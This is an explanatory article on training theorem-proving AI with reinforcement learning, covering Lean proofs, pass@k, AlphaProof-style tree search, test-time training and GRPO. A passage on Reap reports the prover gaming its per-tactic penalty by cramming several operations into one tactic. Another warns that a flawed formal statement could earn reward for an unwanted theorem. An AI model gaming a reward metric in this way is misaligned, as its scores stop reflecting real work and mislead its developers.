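# Reinforcement learning for mathematical proof, and how stable the resulting provers are

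## Machine-checked proofs and learning from reward

Reinforcement learning for mathematical proof trains AI systems, called provers, to prove theorems. The prover attempts a proof, a checker accepts or rejects it, and training makes attempts like the accepted ones more likely. The checker may be a proof assistant, which is software that verifies proofs written as code, or a grader that reads proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. A prover is stable if it does about equally well on a problem when someone rewords it, rewrites it in an equivalent form or places it in a different context. Capable provers are often unstable, and may solve a theorem almost every time in one form and almost never in another.

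### A very short proof in Lean

A formal proof is one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A person could in principle do this by hand, but the number of steps makes a computer necessary in practice. Hales (2026) reports in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that Lean is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. Leo de Moura introduced Lean in 2013 while at Microsoft. It is also a programming language, so statements and proofs are both written as code. Its shared mathematical library, Mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, and a new proof can cite any of them.

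The theorem below is a cut-down version of an example in Lean's *Tactics*, a chapter of the official tutorial.

```
theorem both (p q : Prop) (hp : p) (hq : q) : q ∧ p := by
  apply And.intro
  exact hq
  exact hp
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement. Here `p` and `q` stand for arbitrary propositions, `hp` and `hq` are names for the assumptions that each of them holds, and `q ∧ p` means "q and p". The word `by` opens a list of tactics, commands that each perform one proof step. At any moment Lean keeps a proof state, the list of goals still to be proved with the assumptions available for each. It begins with a single goal:

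```
p q : Prop, hp : p, hq : q ⊢ q ∧ p
```

The symbol `⊢` separates the assumptions from the goal still to be proved. The tactic `apply And.intro` uses the rule that an "and" follows from its two halves, and replaces the goal with two smaller ones, `⊢ q` and `⊢ p`. Then `exact hq` closes `⊢ q` using the assumption `hq`, which is a proof of `q`, and `exact hp` closes `⊢ p` in the same way. No goals remain, and the online version of the Lean tutorial then displays "All goals completed!" If the second tactic had been `exact hp`, Lean would have reported an error, because `hp` proves `p` and the goal was `q`.

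The tactics are instructions for building an object called a proof term, in this case `And.intro hq hp`. In Lean a statement is a type, and a proof of it is a value of that type. A small core program, the kernel, checks that the finished term has the type given by the statement. This check matters a great deal for AI because the kernel rejects any term that results from an honest mistake in a tactic, however long, clever or buggy the tactic is.

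### What the kernel certifies

When the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. The Lean reference manual also advises users to print the list of axioms a theorem depends on. The placeholder `sorry`, which marks a gap in a proof, appears in that list as an extra axiom. The kernel itself can have bugs. Release notes from Lean (2026) describe one, fixed in July, that let a malicious program obtain a "proof" of any statement.

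The kernel does not check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. A hasty formal version covers all natural numbers a, b and c, which in Lean include 0. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, that version is false. The statement still compiles, but no proof of it ever will, which at least exposes the mistake. A mistake that made the statement too easy to prove would be worse, since a prover could then earn reward for a theorem that nobody wanted.

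A competent reader finds the Fermat mistake in seconds, but other statements take far more reading. At the time of the post, a proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relied on over 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom had a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and the statement it proved depended on around 5,600 lines of essential definitions in an AI-generated library. The blog's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of these definitions, and thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that the proof existed.

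### Policy, attempt, reward, update

A prover's policy is a probability distribution over what to write next, given the theorem and perhaps the current proof state. Some provers choose one tactic at a time and see the new proof state after each, while others write the whole proof before Lean checks anything. An attempt is one sample from the policy. The reward is a number that depends on Lean's verdict. In the simplest case, it is 1 for an accepted proof and 0 otherwise. The update adjusts the policy's parameters to make rewarded choices more probable.

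For the theorem above, an early policy might pick `apply And.intro` with probability 0.5, then the right assumption for each of the two goals with probability 0.6. If every other choice fails, an attempt succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.18. Lean rejects most attempts, and these receive no reward. Training on the accepted attempts requires no example proof from a person, and it might raise the three probabilities to 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, so that an attempt succeeds about 65% of the time.

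The probability that one attempt at a given statement yields an accepted proof is the success rate, s. For a statement T it is the total probability that the policy assigns to valid proofs:

s(T) = Σ p(proof | T) · r(proof),

where the sum runs over all possible proofs and r is 1 for a valid proof and 0 otherwise. Differentiating with respect to the policy's parameters gives

∇s(T) = E[ r(proof) · ∇ log p(proof | T) ],

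where E is the average over attempts sampled from the policy. A training program can estimate the right-hand side by making some attempts, discarding the failures and nudging the parameters toward the successes. The formula also shows a weakness of learning from reward. If every attempt at a theorem fails, every term is zero and the policy learns nothing from it.

Practical systems work around this. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) describes a small open prover whose design largely follows AlphaProof, a much larger system from Google DeepMind. The model first trains on human-written material, because even producing valid and varied tactics is hard for an untrained model. It then attempts theorems from a large collection and trains on steps drawn from its stored successful proofs, mixed with some human-written examples. The program samples a theorem less often if the prover has never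 proved it after several tries or now proves it every time. The reward is minus the depth of the proof's tree of goals and subgoals, rather than simply 0 or 1, which favors short arguments that split a problem into independent parts.

### Counting successes

Provers usually get more than one try, and researchers report pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a single problem the expected value is easy to derive. One attempt fails with probability 1 − s. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − s)ᵏ, so

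pass@k = 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ.

The early policy in the example, with s = 0.18, has a pass@1 of 18% and a pass@16 of about 96%. A benchmark's expected pass@k is the average of the pass@k values for its problems. NanoProof reaches 50.8% pass@16 on the test half of MiniF2F, a collection of 488 formal problems from mathematical olympiads and undergraduate courses. We can't tell from that score alone whether the prover solves half the problems reliably and the rest never, or whether it solves many of them only on some attempts.

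Large values of k also hide differences in s. A prover with s = 0.9 is almost certain to succeed within 16 attempts, and one with s = 0.3 still does so 99.7% of the time, so a threefold drop in the single-attempt success rate would barely change pass@16. On hard problems, however, where s is tiny, pass@k is close to k times s, and a tenfold drop in s causes a nearly tenfold drop in pass@k.

### Proofs in ordinary language

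Most mathematics is written for people, in prose and symbols that a kernel cannot check. Training on it therefore needs another verifier, meaning whatever decides whether a proof earns reward. A fixed rule can compare a final numerical answer with a known one, but a bad argument can still reach a correct answer. Humans can grade proofs, but training needs so many verdicts that the grader is usually another language model. Such a grader can miss a gap or reject a sound but unfamiliar argument. Errors can also be missed in published work. Xena notes that three papers in a large AI-generated release of October 2026 have been withdrawn over a sign error, and that none of the three came with Lean code.

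In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Benjamin Friedman draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a skeptic who resists every claim until the argument compels belief. In his account, Lean mechanizes the skeptic, but he thinks its certificate is a poor substitute for human skepticism, because a mathematician who accepts it without studying the argument is still deferring to an authority. This is a fair complaint about mathematical understanding, but it has less force against Lean as a source of reward, because training requires only a reliable verdict.

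The older objection to formal proof was the labor it required. Hales estimated that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest packing of spheres, took roughly 20 work-years. AI now does much of this work through autoformalization, the automatic translation of ordinary mathematical text into a formal language. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its system had generated in 11 days. Prose is still more flexible for finding an argument, but turning prose into a checkable proof now takes much less human labor.

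### What stability means

The small theorem above has many equivalent versions. An author could ask for `p ∧ q` instead of `q ∧ p`, list the assumptions in another order, or call them `h₁` and `h₂`. The old proof may then fail, because after a renaming, `exact hq` refers to something that does not exist. A stable prover would succeed as often on these versions as on the original, though its proofs may differ. For problems in ordinary language, the changes might be a paraphrase, different letters for the variables, or an irrelevant paragraph before the question.

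Current provers can have drastically different success rates on equivalent statements. In *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?*, Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) found such pairs of statements when they tested DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a language model that writes whole Lean proofs. Some pairs differed only in the order of arguments or by a step of elementary algebra.

A prover's instability does not cast doubt on a proof that the kernel has accepted. The kernel checks only the proof term against the statement, so a proof found once in a thousand attempts is as valid as one found every time. It may also help prove other versions of the theorem. If a tactic turns statement T into statement T′, then putting that tactic in front of a proof of T′ gives a proof of T. A correct prose proof is also correct whoever wrote it, but a grader's approval is weaker evidence of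 correctness than the kernel's, and the grader's judgment may itself depend on wording.

Instability does affect which problems get solved. Suppose that s is 0.2 for one version of a theorem and 0.002 for another. Sixteen attempts succeed about 97% of the time on the first and 3% on the second, so incidental phrasing determines whether the prover appears able to solve the problem. Instability also affects how far to trust a benchmark score. A benchmark normally contains one version of each problem, and its score measures performance on those versions. Someone who gives the prover a new theorem, in whatever notation they happen to use, may see quite different results.

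### Open problems in 2026

In May 2026, *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) reported an AI agent that resolved 9 of 353 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an encyclopedia of integer sequences, all with formal proofs. On October 6, OpenAI released a large set of results on open problems from an internal model, with Lean formalizations of many of them. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Xena counts 722 papers in the release and finds that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, then found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, long the most prominent open question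 in mathematics, through repeated exchanges with the company's model Claude. He released it on November 20 as 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified both the formal statement of the hypothesis and the proof. The formal statement was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's library proves exactly that statement. Several separately written proof checkers, including Lean's own kernel, accepted the proof. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Claude's attempts at a readable version had run to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge chose to publish only the code, so there was no conventional paper to referee.

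## Provers that search one step at a time: AlphaProof and its relatives

AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind system that NanoProof largely follows, is a tree-search prover. A neural network chooses one Lean tactic at a time based on the current proof state, and if an attempt fails, the system can return to any earlier state and try another tactic. By contrast, a language model that writes a whole proof before Lean checks anything has to predict how each tactic will change the goals, and one wrong prediction near the start can invalidate the rest of the proof.

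### The training loop

People have written too few Lean proofs to train a strong prover by imitation alone. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), the developers instead generated many formal problems and had AlphaProof find its own proofs. The team fine-tuned Gemini, Google's general-purpose language model, to translate written problems into Lean statements, and translated about a million problems this way. Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, report that this produced about 80 million formal statements. They add that the translations did not all have to be faithful, since even an inaccurate one is a definite mathematical claim that the prover can practice on.

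AlphaProof then searches for a way to prove or disprove each statement. Disproofs are useful because a small translation error can turn a true theorem into a false statement, and a system that looked only for proofs would learn nothing from it. Lean checks whatever the search finds. The training program takes each verified proof or disproof, extracts pairs of a proof state and the tactic that worked there, and trains the network to give those tactics a higher probability. The improved network succeeds on harder statements, and their proofs supply the next round of pairs. DeepMind ran this loop on millions of statements over several weeks.

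The loop works because the network with search is stronger than the network alone. The network may assign a probability of 5% to the only useful tactic in some state. A search can find that the tactic helps by trying it, and training then raises its probability, so later searches reach it sooner. AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program, learned chess, shogi and Go this way by playing against itself. AlphaProof uses the same algorithm. Its network is both the policy and a critic, which estimates how promising a proof state is.

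### AND-OR trees

A Go player can concentrate on the opponent's most likely reply, but a prover has to prove every goal that a tactic leaves behind. The search tree therefore has two kinds of nodes. At an OR node, the prover chooses among tactics and needs only one to succeed. An AND node holds the several goals left by a tactic, all of which must be proved.

Several tactics might make progress on the formula 0 + 1 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2, so it is an OR node. The tactic `induction n` replaces it with two goals, which form an AND node. The first is the base case, where n is 0, and the second is the induction step, which is to prove the formula for n + 1 assuming it holds for n.

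NanoProof's reward for a finished proof is minus the depth of its tree, so the value of a goal follows from the values of the goals below it:

v(goal) = −1 + min(v(subgoal 1), v(subgoal 2), …).

A tactic that leaves no subgoals gives a value of −1. Suppose that, in a proof by induction, the base case takes one tactic and the induction step takes three in a row. Their values are −1 and −3. The whole proof has value −4, which is the smaller of these values minus one for the induction tactic. The proof contains five tactics, but only the longest chain counts. Shortening the induction step by one tactic would raise the value to −3, while no change to the base case could raise it. Splitting a problem into independent branches can also give a higher value. Ten tactics in a row have value −10, whereas a tactic that leaves two independent branches of five tactics each has value −6.

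Splitting also lets the program divide its effort freely among the goals. If it treated the proof state as a single list, it would normally have to finish the first goal before starting the last, even if the last was impossible. But some goals can't be separated because they share an unknown. Kripner and Straka give the example of proving 2 ≤ 5 by transitivity, which leaves the goals 2 ≤ ?m and ?m ≤ 5 with the number ?m undetermined. Choosing 7 for ?m would make the first inequality true and the second false. Their program keeps such goals together in one node until a tactic has determined the shared unknown.

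### Selection, expansion and backpropagation

AlphaProof and its relatives explore this tree with Monte Carlo tree search, a method from game-playing programs that concentrates on promising branches while still sampling others. The program starts with a tree containing only the theorem, then repeats three phases, often hundreds or thousands of times.

In the selection phase, it walks down the tree to a place worth extending. At each goal g it picks the tactic a with the highest score under AlphaZero's rule:

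score(g, a) = Q(g, a) + c · P(g, a) · √N(g) / (1 + N(g, a)).

Q is high for tactics that have looked good so far. P is the policy's probability for the tactic, N(g) is the number of visits to the goal, and N(g, a) is the number of times the search has tried the tactic from that goal. The second term is large for tactics with high policy probability that the search has seldom tried. The factor c sets the weight of this term and grows slowly as visits accumulate.

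Since values here are negative depths, the program has to convert them into a Q that rises as the estimated proof gets shorter. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *REAP*, give the conversion for Reap, their open search program modeled on AlphaProof:

Q(g, a) = γ^(−V−1).

V is the estimated value of the goal if the prover uses this tactic, counting the tactic itself, and γ is 0.99. A tactic expected to finish the goal at once has V = −1 and Q = 1.

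Suppose the program has visited a goal 100 times. It has tried induction 60 times, with V = −4 and P = 0.3, and a rewriting tactic once, with V = −6 and P = 0.2. Under Reap's settings, c is now about 0.032. Induction scores 0.970 + 0.002 = 0.972, and the rewriting tactic scores 0.951 + 0.032 = 0.983, so the program tries the rewriting tactic next, even though that tactic's estimated proof is longer. If V is still −6 after two more visits, the tactic's score falls to 0.967, and the program goes back to induction.

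At an AND node, Reap does the opposite and prioritizes the subgoal with the longest estimated proof. Proving the theorem requires proving every subgoal, so if the hardest one turns out to be impossible, any work on the others is wasted.

The expansion phase begins when the program reaches a goal that needs new tactics. The policy writes several candidates, six at a time in both NanoProof and Reap, and Lean runs them immediately. The program discards any that cause errors. In one run, NanoProof also rejected 18% of the valid tactics because they led back to a goal already on the same path. When NanoProof compares goals, it ignores names, order and spacing, but it still counts an algebraic rearrangement of an old goal as new.

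Unlike a chess position, which has a finite list of legal moves, a proof goal has an unlimited supply of possible tactics, and the first six sampled may all be useless. AlphaProof therefore uses progressive sampling, which draws more tactics from the policy at goals that the search keeps revisiting. Under Reap's settings, a goal gets a second batch after about 150 visits and a third after about 470.

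The critic, trained on the true depths of earlier proofs, estimates the value of each new goal. Backpropagation then passes these values up the tree, taking the minimum at AND nodes and averaging the results of successive visits at OR nodes. When every goal in some complete set of branches has a proof, Reap replays the chosen tactics from the start and has Lean check the whole result.

It is unclear how much the critic contributes. When Wang and colleagues set all of its estimates to zero in their finished prover, it solved 193 problems instead of 195 on the test half of MiniF2F, and its average proof length grew from 16.5 to 17.4 tactics. But the policy had already learned from searches that used the critic, so a system that never has one may do much worse.

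### Choosing what to practice on

In AlphaProof and NanoProof, a component called the matchmaker selects which theorems the prover attempts during training. It favors those the prover proves on some attempts but not on others.

NanoProof practices less on theorems that it never proves or always proves. It also practices less on any theorem with a one-tactic proof, since no shorter proof exists. AlphaProof, according to Chen and Jiang, keeps attempting unsolved problems and gives them larger search budgets after repeated failures. In each of its first four stages, Reap goes through all of its roughly 25,000 training problems. It starts with 512 rounds of search per attempt and doubles that budget from one stage to the next.

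These rules work on individual statements. If a prover is weak on one phrasing of a theorem, NanoProof's matchmaker will reduce practice on that phrasing, even if the prover handles an equivalent one easily. This could preserve a performance gap between the two phrasings that more practice would have removed, although nobody seems to have measured the effect.

### HyperTree Proof Search

The combination of AND-OR search and learning in a loop is older than AlphaProof. In 2016, the prover Holophrasm used a neural network to search AND-OR trees. The 2022 paper *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (Lample, Lachaux and colleagues), led by researchers at Meta, added continuous training on the prover's own searches and applied the method to Lean.

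In HyperTree Proof Search, a critic estimates the probability that the prover can prove a goal, and the value of a set of subgoals is the product of their probabilities. If the base case of an induction has probability 0.9 and the induction step 0.5, the pair has value 0.45. Multiplying assumes that successes on different subgoals are independent, and it penalizes proofs with many parts, since ten subgoals at 0.9 each have a combined value of 0.35. Under the depth rule, ten easy subgoals score no worse than one. Another difference is that each round of HyperTree Proof Search descends into all the subgoals of a chosen tactic at once, so a single round can complete a proof.

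Lample and colleagues also tested whether learning helps beyond the extra attempts it brings. On a set of theorems in Metamath, an older formal language, a model with fixed parameters leveled off at 66%, while one that kept learning from its searches proved more than 74% after seven days with the same number of attempts. In a simpler environment for proving algebraic identities, training without a critic cut the success rate from 78.1% to 65.6%, a much bigger loss than in Reap.

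The choice of proofs to learn from mattered even more. The same system solved 78.1% of the identities when it trained only on the shortest proofs found for each goal, and 40.6% when it trained on all the proofs found. Search tends to leave useless steps in a proof, and training on these teaches the policy to repeat them. NanoProof tries to remove them by deleting tactics one by one and checking whether the proof still works. In one run, this shortened 59% of the proofs that had more than one tactic. A proof that x² + 49 = (x + 7i)(x − 7i) shrank from 30 tactics to three.

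### The 2024 olympiad

DeepMind tested AlphaProof on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for pre-university students with six problems worth seven points each. AlphaProof worked on algebra, number theory and combinatorics, and a separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, worked on geometry. People first translated the problems into formal language. The systems then had to find the answer, where a problem asked for one, and prove it correct.

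AlphaProof solved both algebra problems and the number theory problem. One of these was the hardest problem in the contest, and only five contestants had solved it. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem 19 seconds after receiving its formal version. Neither system solved either of the combinatorics problems. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers scored the solutions and gave all four full marks, for a total of 28 out of 42, a silver-medal score one point below gold.

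The systems' results are only loosely comparable with the contestants'. Students had two sessions of four and a half hours, whereas the systems solved one problem within minutes and needed up to three days for others. AlphaProof was also still training during the contest, on problems derived from the ones it was trying to solve. The result is limited as evidence of stability because it covers only one carefully prepared hand translation of each problem. It does not show whether AlphaProof would have solved the hardest problem from a translation that another expert might reasonably have written.

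### Smaller, open provers

DeepMind released neither AlphaProof's training data nor code that others could run, and few laboratories could afford to repeat the work. According to the reported figures that Kripner and Straka list, translating the problems took 100,000 TPU-days (days of computation on one of Google's AI chips), and the main reinforcement learning took 80,000.

NanoProof is an attempt to rebuild this kind of prover from scratch on a budget that a university group can afford. The team trained its billion-parameter network first on general mathematical text, then on about 258,000 proof steps from Mathlib, which required converting proofs written for human readers into trees of small steps. Reinforcement learning on about 97,000 machine-translated statements then took 45 hours on eight graphics processors. The table compares NanoProof with the two closest earlier systems on the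 test half of MiniF2F. ABEL is a 2024 successor to HyperTree Proof Search for the current version of Lean.

| Prover | Attempts per problem | Problems solved | Estimated compute, NanoProof = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyperTree Proof Search | 64 | 41.0% | about 90 |
| ABEL | 32 | 41.3% | about 7 |
| NanoProof | 16 | 50.8% | 1 |

By the same estimate, AlphaProof used more than 10,000 times as much compute as NanoProof. These figures are rough because Kripner and Straka converted them from reported hardware use, and the systems ran on different versions of Lean with different search budgets. NanoProof is also far weaker than AlphaProof and can't solve problems from the IMO or the Putnam, a hard contest for undergraduates. The team lacked the computing power to test most of its design choices separately. One choice it did test, forcing the six proposed tactics to begin differently, added two percentage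 points when the search was very short.

Reap reaches a much higher score by starting from an existing language model. Its network, Reaper-1, has 1.7 billion parameters and is based on a small Qwen model. A separate, larger model looks up relevant Mathlib theorems for it. After 60 GPU-days of reinforcement learning, the system solves 79.9% of the MiniF2F test problems within 32 attempts. Part of this score is due to the lookup model. Replacing it with one of Lean's simpler built-in methods lowered the score to 75.8%, and replacing it with another lowered it to 67.6%.

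Wang and colleagues also examined how reinforcement learning had changed the proofs. On 151 problems that the model could solve both before and after training, the average proof fell from 21.7 steps to 5.2. Part of the improvement seems real, since the later proofs more often establish a useful intermediate claim and then build on it. But the typical tactic also grew from 19 characters to 66, and Lean took more than three times as long to run it. Reap applies a one-unit penalty to each tactic, however much the tactic does, so the model could reduce its total penalty by packing several operations into one step. The proofs are still valid, but the number of steps is now a poorer measure of the work they contain.

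More search helps Reap only a little. Increasing the rounds of search per attempt sixteenfold, from 512 to 8,192, raised the number of problems it solved from 188 to 195 out of 244.

### Search as a tool for language models

By 2026 DeepMind was using AlphaProof mainly as a component. In the agent that resolved nine of the Erdős problems, a general language model outlines a proof in Lean, leaves gaps for the difficult parts and can send them to AlphaProof. In their paper on this agent, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues give an example from a problem about sums of numbers with restricted digits. AlphaProof failed on one large gap after about ten minutes. The language model then split the argument into smaller lemmas, and AlphaProof proved all of them in under three minutes.

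A simpler agent, using only a language model and error messages from Lean, later solved the same nine problems but cost more on the harder ones. This suggests that strong language models can do without a specialized search program. It is weaker evidence that the two agents are equally capable, because the team tested the simpler agent only on problems that the full one had already solved. The full agent also kept and ranked earlier attempts, so AlphaProof may not be the only reason it cost less on the harder problems.

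Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, found a similar division in a different task, writing programs together with Lean proofs of their correctness. One form of tree search solved more of the moderately difficult cases and used less text, but a single agent that kept working did better on the hardest cases, where long uninterrupted effort seemed to matter most.

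### Test-time reinforcement learning

For its hardest problems, AlphaProof trains its network further after receiving the problem. Ordinary search leaves the network unchanged, so nothing learned in one failed attempt carries over to the next. Rute (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for solving a single theorem*, a discussion on the Lean community's forum, points out that this is wasteful. If one branch of a search struggles with a certain type of goal, other branches and later searches will struggle with similar goals too, without benefiting from what the others found. Further training is a way to share those findings.

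The procedure starts by generating variants of the target theorem. According to Chen and Jiang, a language model writes most of them. A variant may drop a condition, generalize the claim, move it to a related setting or slightly alter an assumption. Rute cites examples from a podcast interview with DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli, such as proving a statement only for even numbers, rational numbers or numbers below some bound. AlphaProof then runs its usual training loop on the target and these variants alone. It proves the easier ones, trains on their proofs and retries the rest until it proves the target or runs out of time.

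Variants are needed because the network learns nothing from a target T on which every attempt fails. A variant V that it sometimes proves does supply a direction in which to change it. Suppose that training on V moves the network's parameters by a small multiple η of ∇s(V), the direction that most increases the success rate on V. The success rate on the target then changes by approximately

Δ log s(T) ≈ η · ∇log s(T) · ∇s(V),

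where the last product is the inner product of two vectors. If the changes that help with V also help with T, the product is positive and s(T) grows. If the two have nothing in common, practice on V does nothing for T. The growth is proportional, so a very small success rate can rise a long way. Thirteen doublings take it from one in a million to almost one in a hundred, at which point an ordinary search has a good chance of finding a proof.

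This training takes a lot of compute. Kripner and Straka put it at 500 TPU-days per problem for AlphaProof. At that rate, the 244 test problems in MiniF2F would take 122,000 TPU-days, more than the main reinforcement learning run used.

Other provers have adopted the idea in different forms. *From Solvers to Research*, a 2026 survey, lists a score of 92.2% on the MiniF2F test problems for Kimina-Prover, a 72-billion-parameter language model, using test-time reinforcement learning and a search for useful lemmas. It also lists 80.7% for a preview version of the model with 8,192 attempts per problem. The 11.5-point difference overstates the gain from the extra training, because the model itself had also improved between the two results. Goedel-Prover-V2 reached 92.6% with 1,024 attempts and self-correction. Small differences between such scores mean little. Bailey (2025) explains in *Kimina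 Prover 72B Release Discussion Thread* that Kimina-Prover's team used a version of MiniF2F with some additional corrections.

*Aristotle* (2025) describes a prover that practices on lemmas instead of variants. A language model breaks the target into lemmas, and the prover attempts them along with the target. If the target remains unproved, the program retrains the prover on records of these searches and starts again. Before the 2025 IMO, this method solved difficult problems that the version without this retraining had missed with the same search budget. Retraining also helped with recently introduced definitions. Lean has few ready-made theorems about these, so the prover has to learn how to combine basic facts.

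Self-generated problems are also useful when there is no particular target. *Bourbaki* (2025) describes an earlier system, STP, in which one role invents conjectures and another tries to prove them. The inventor trains on conjectures that the prover barely managed to prove, so the problems get harder as the prover improves. STP creates new problems, whereas a matchmaker selects problems at the edge of the prover's ability from a fixed collection. In *ThetaEvolve*, Su, Zeng and colleagues (2026) extend test-time learning beyond proofs to open optimization problems, where the model learns from its own attempts to improve on the best known solution.

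### How far a solution carries over

AlphaProof needs days of test-time training on variants of a target problem, even after practicing on tens of millions of problems. The success of this method suggests that what a network learns from one problem helps with close relatives, but often too little to solve them without further training. If proving one theorem made a network good at all related ones, the earlier practice should have covered most olympiad problems already. Some learning must still carry over, because otherwise training on variants would not help with the target.

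Experiments by Lample and colleagues allow a rough measurement. They trained one copy of their prover on a curriculum set of Lean problems and another on MiniF2F's validation set, then evaluated both copies on both sets and on the test problems.

| Training problems | Curriculum set | Validation set | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written proofs only | 20.8% | 38.5% | 35.3% |
| With practice on the curriculum set | 42.5% | 47.5% | 40.6% |
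| With practice on the validation set | 32.1% | 58.6% | 41.0% |

Practice on either set helped with the other. For example, training on the curriculum problems raised the score on the validation problems from 38.5% to 47.5%. But each copy scored 10 or 11 percentage points higher on the set it had practiced on than the other copy did. They scored almost equally on the test problems, which neither had seen. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the benefit of direct practice, because the scores on practiced sets count any success during training, while the other scores count only successes within 64 attempts.

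The Metamath results avoid that problem by allowing eight attempts throughout. Training that included the validation theorems raised the score on them from 61.0% to 81.0%. The score on unseen test theorems rose from 55.8% to 65.6%, so about half of the gain carried over to new theorems. Some of the rest may be memorization, since the prover had trained on its own proofs of many validation theorems and could repeat them.

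These problems differ mathematically. A proof for even numbers does not establish the result for odd ones, and a prover may solve a theorem's special cases but fail on the theorem itself because it is harder. Reformulations have the same mathematical content, and a proof of one version needs only a short conversion to prove the other. The need for test-time training is therefore only indirect evidence about how provers handle them. A prover could be poor at moving from special cases to a general theorem and still be perfectly stable under rewording.

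The two issues may overlap in practice. Some variants may be equivalent to the target or imply it, and the network may find one of these much easier to prove. That proof, plus a short conversion, would solve the original problem. Some of the gain from test-time training may therefore come from finding an easier statement rather than from gaining mathematical skill. To separate the two effects, one could give the prover without test-time training the same variants and the same amount of computing, and count how often it proves a version that implies the target.

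## Language models trained to write whole formal proofs

Whole-proof provers are language models that write a complete proof before Lean checks any of it. They need no search program or critic, so training them is much like training any other language model to reason. Most additions to the basic method restore some of the feedback that a tree search gets after every tactic. By late 2026, the strongest systems had gone further by pairing general-purpose language models with Lean, sometimes letting the models revise one proof for days.

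### From a pretrained model to a prover

Developers start with a model pretrained on a large body of text and code. They train it on statements paired with correct proofs so that it learns the format and the common tactics. Expert iteration then supplies more examples through a loop like AlphaProof's. The model attempts many statements, trains on the whole proofs that Lean accepts as it would on human-written ones, and tries again. Finally, developers use reinforcement learning with Lean's verdict as the reward, which also uses failed attempts.

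*Leanabell-Prover-V2* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists scores for three versions of an older prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, that show roughly what each training stage contributed. With 128 attempts per problem (pass@128), the pretrained model solved 29.7% of the MiniF2F test problems. Supervised training raised this to 50.4%, and reinforcement learning to 51.6%. The last gain may be small partly because pass@128 hardly changes when a per-attempt success rate that is already moderate goes up. With 32 attempts, the gain from reinforcement learning was slightly larger, at 1.8 percentage points.

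LongCat-Flash-Prover, a 560-billion-parameter network, relies heavily on expert iteration. In *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), the LongCat team at the Chinese company Meituan describes a procedure that gives the model more help after each failure. The prover first writes several whole proofs of a statement unaided. If Lean rejects them all, the prover uses Lean's messages to revise the attempt with the fewest errors. If that also fails, a version of the model trained to outline proofs splits the theorem into lemmas for the prover to work on. Accepted proofs from every stage become training data, with a preference for short ones that needed few calls to Lean.

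The LongCat team also generates several formal statements of each problem and has the prover attempt different ones. This raises the chance of finding a proof and puts more varied statements into the training data. It might make the finished prover less dependent on wording, but the team measures how many problems the prover solves and does not test this.

### Group Relative Policy Optimization

Most of these provers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant of it for reinforcement learning. The model makes a group of attempts at the same statement, and GRPO scores each attempt against the rest of the group. The score is called the advantage:

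Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r).

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, and the mean and standard deviation are over the group. Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The rarer outcome gets the larger advantage in absolute value. A single success in eight attempts gets +2.65, and a single failure gets −2.65.

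The group average estimates how hard the statement is for the current model. Proximal Policy Optimization, an older method, trains a separate network, called a critic, to make that estimate.

Every token (a word or piece of a word) in an attempt receives the attempt's advantage. The program then changes the model's parameters to increase

average of min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ) − β · KL.

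The average is over all tokens in all attempts. The ratio ρ is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote the attempt. Increasing ρ · A makes tokens from successful attempts more likely and tokens from failed ones less likely. The clip function limits ρ to a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 1.2, so once a token from a successful attempt has become 20% more likely, raising its probability further does not increase the clipped term. KL measures how far the model has moved from a fixed reference model, and β sets the size of the penalty for this.

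### Choosing statements by pass rate

If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the group teaches the model nothing about proving. For a statement with success rate s, the probability that a group of G attempts contains both outcomes is

1 − sᴳ − (1 − s)ᴳ.

Leanabell-Prover-V2, which Ji and colleagues built from existing provers with 7 billion parameters, makes 24 attempts per statement during training. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, a statement with s = 0.25 almost always gives a mixed group, containing both successes and failures. This happens 21% of the time at s = 0.01 and only 2.4% of the time at s = 0.001. Most of the computation used on very hard or very easy statements would therefore be wasted.

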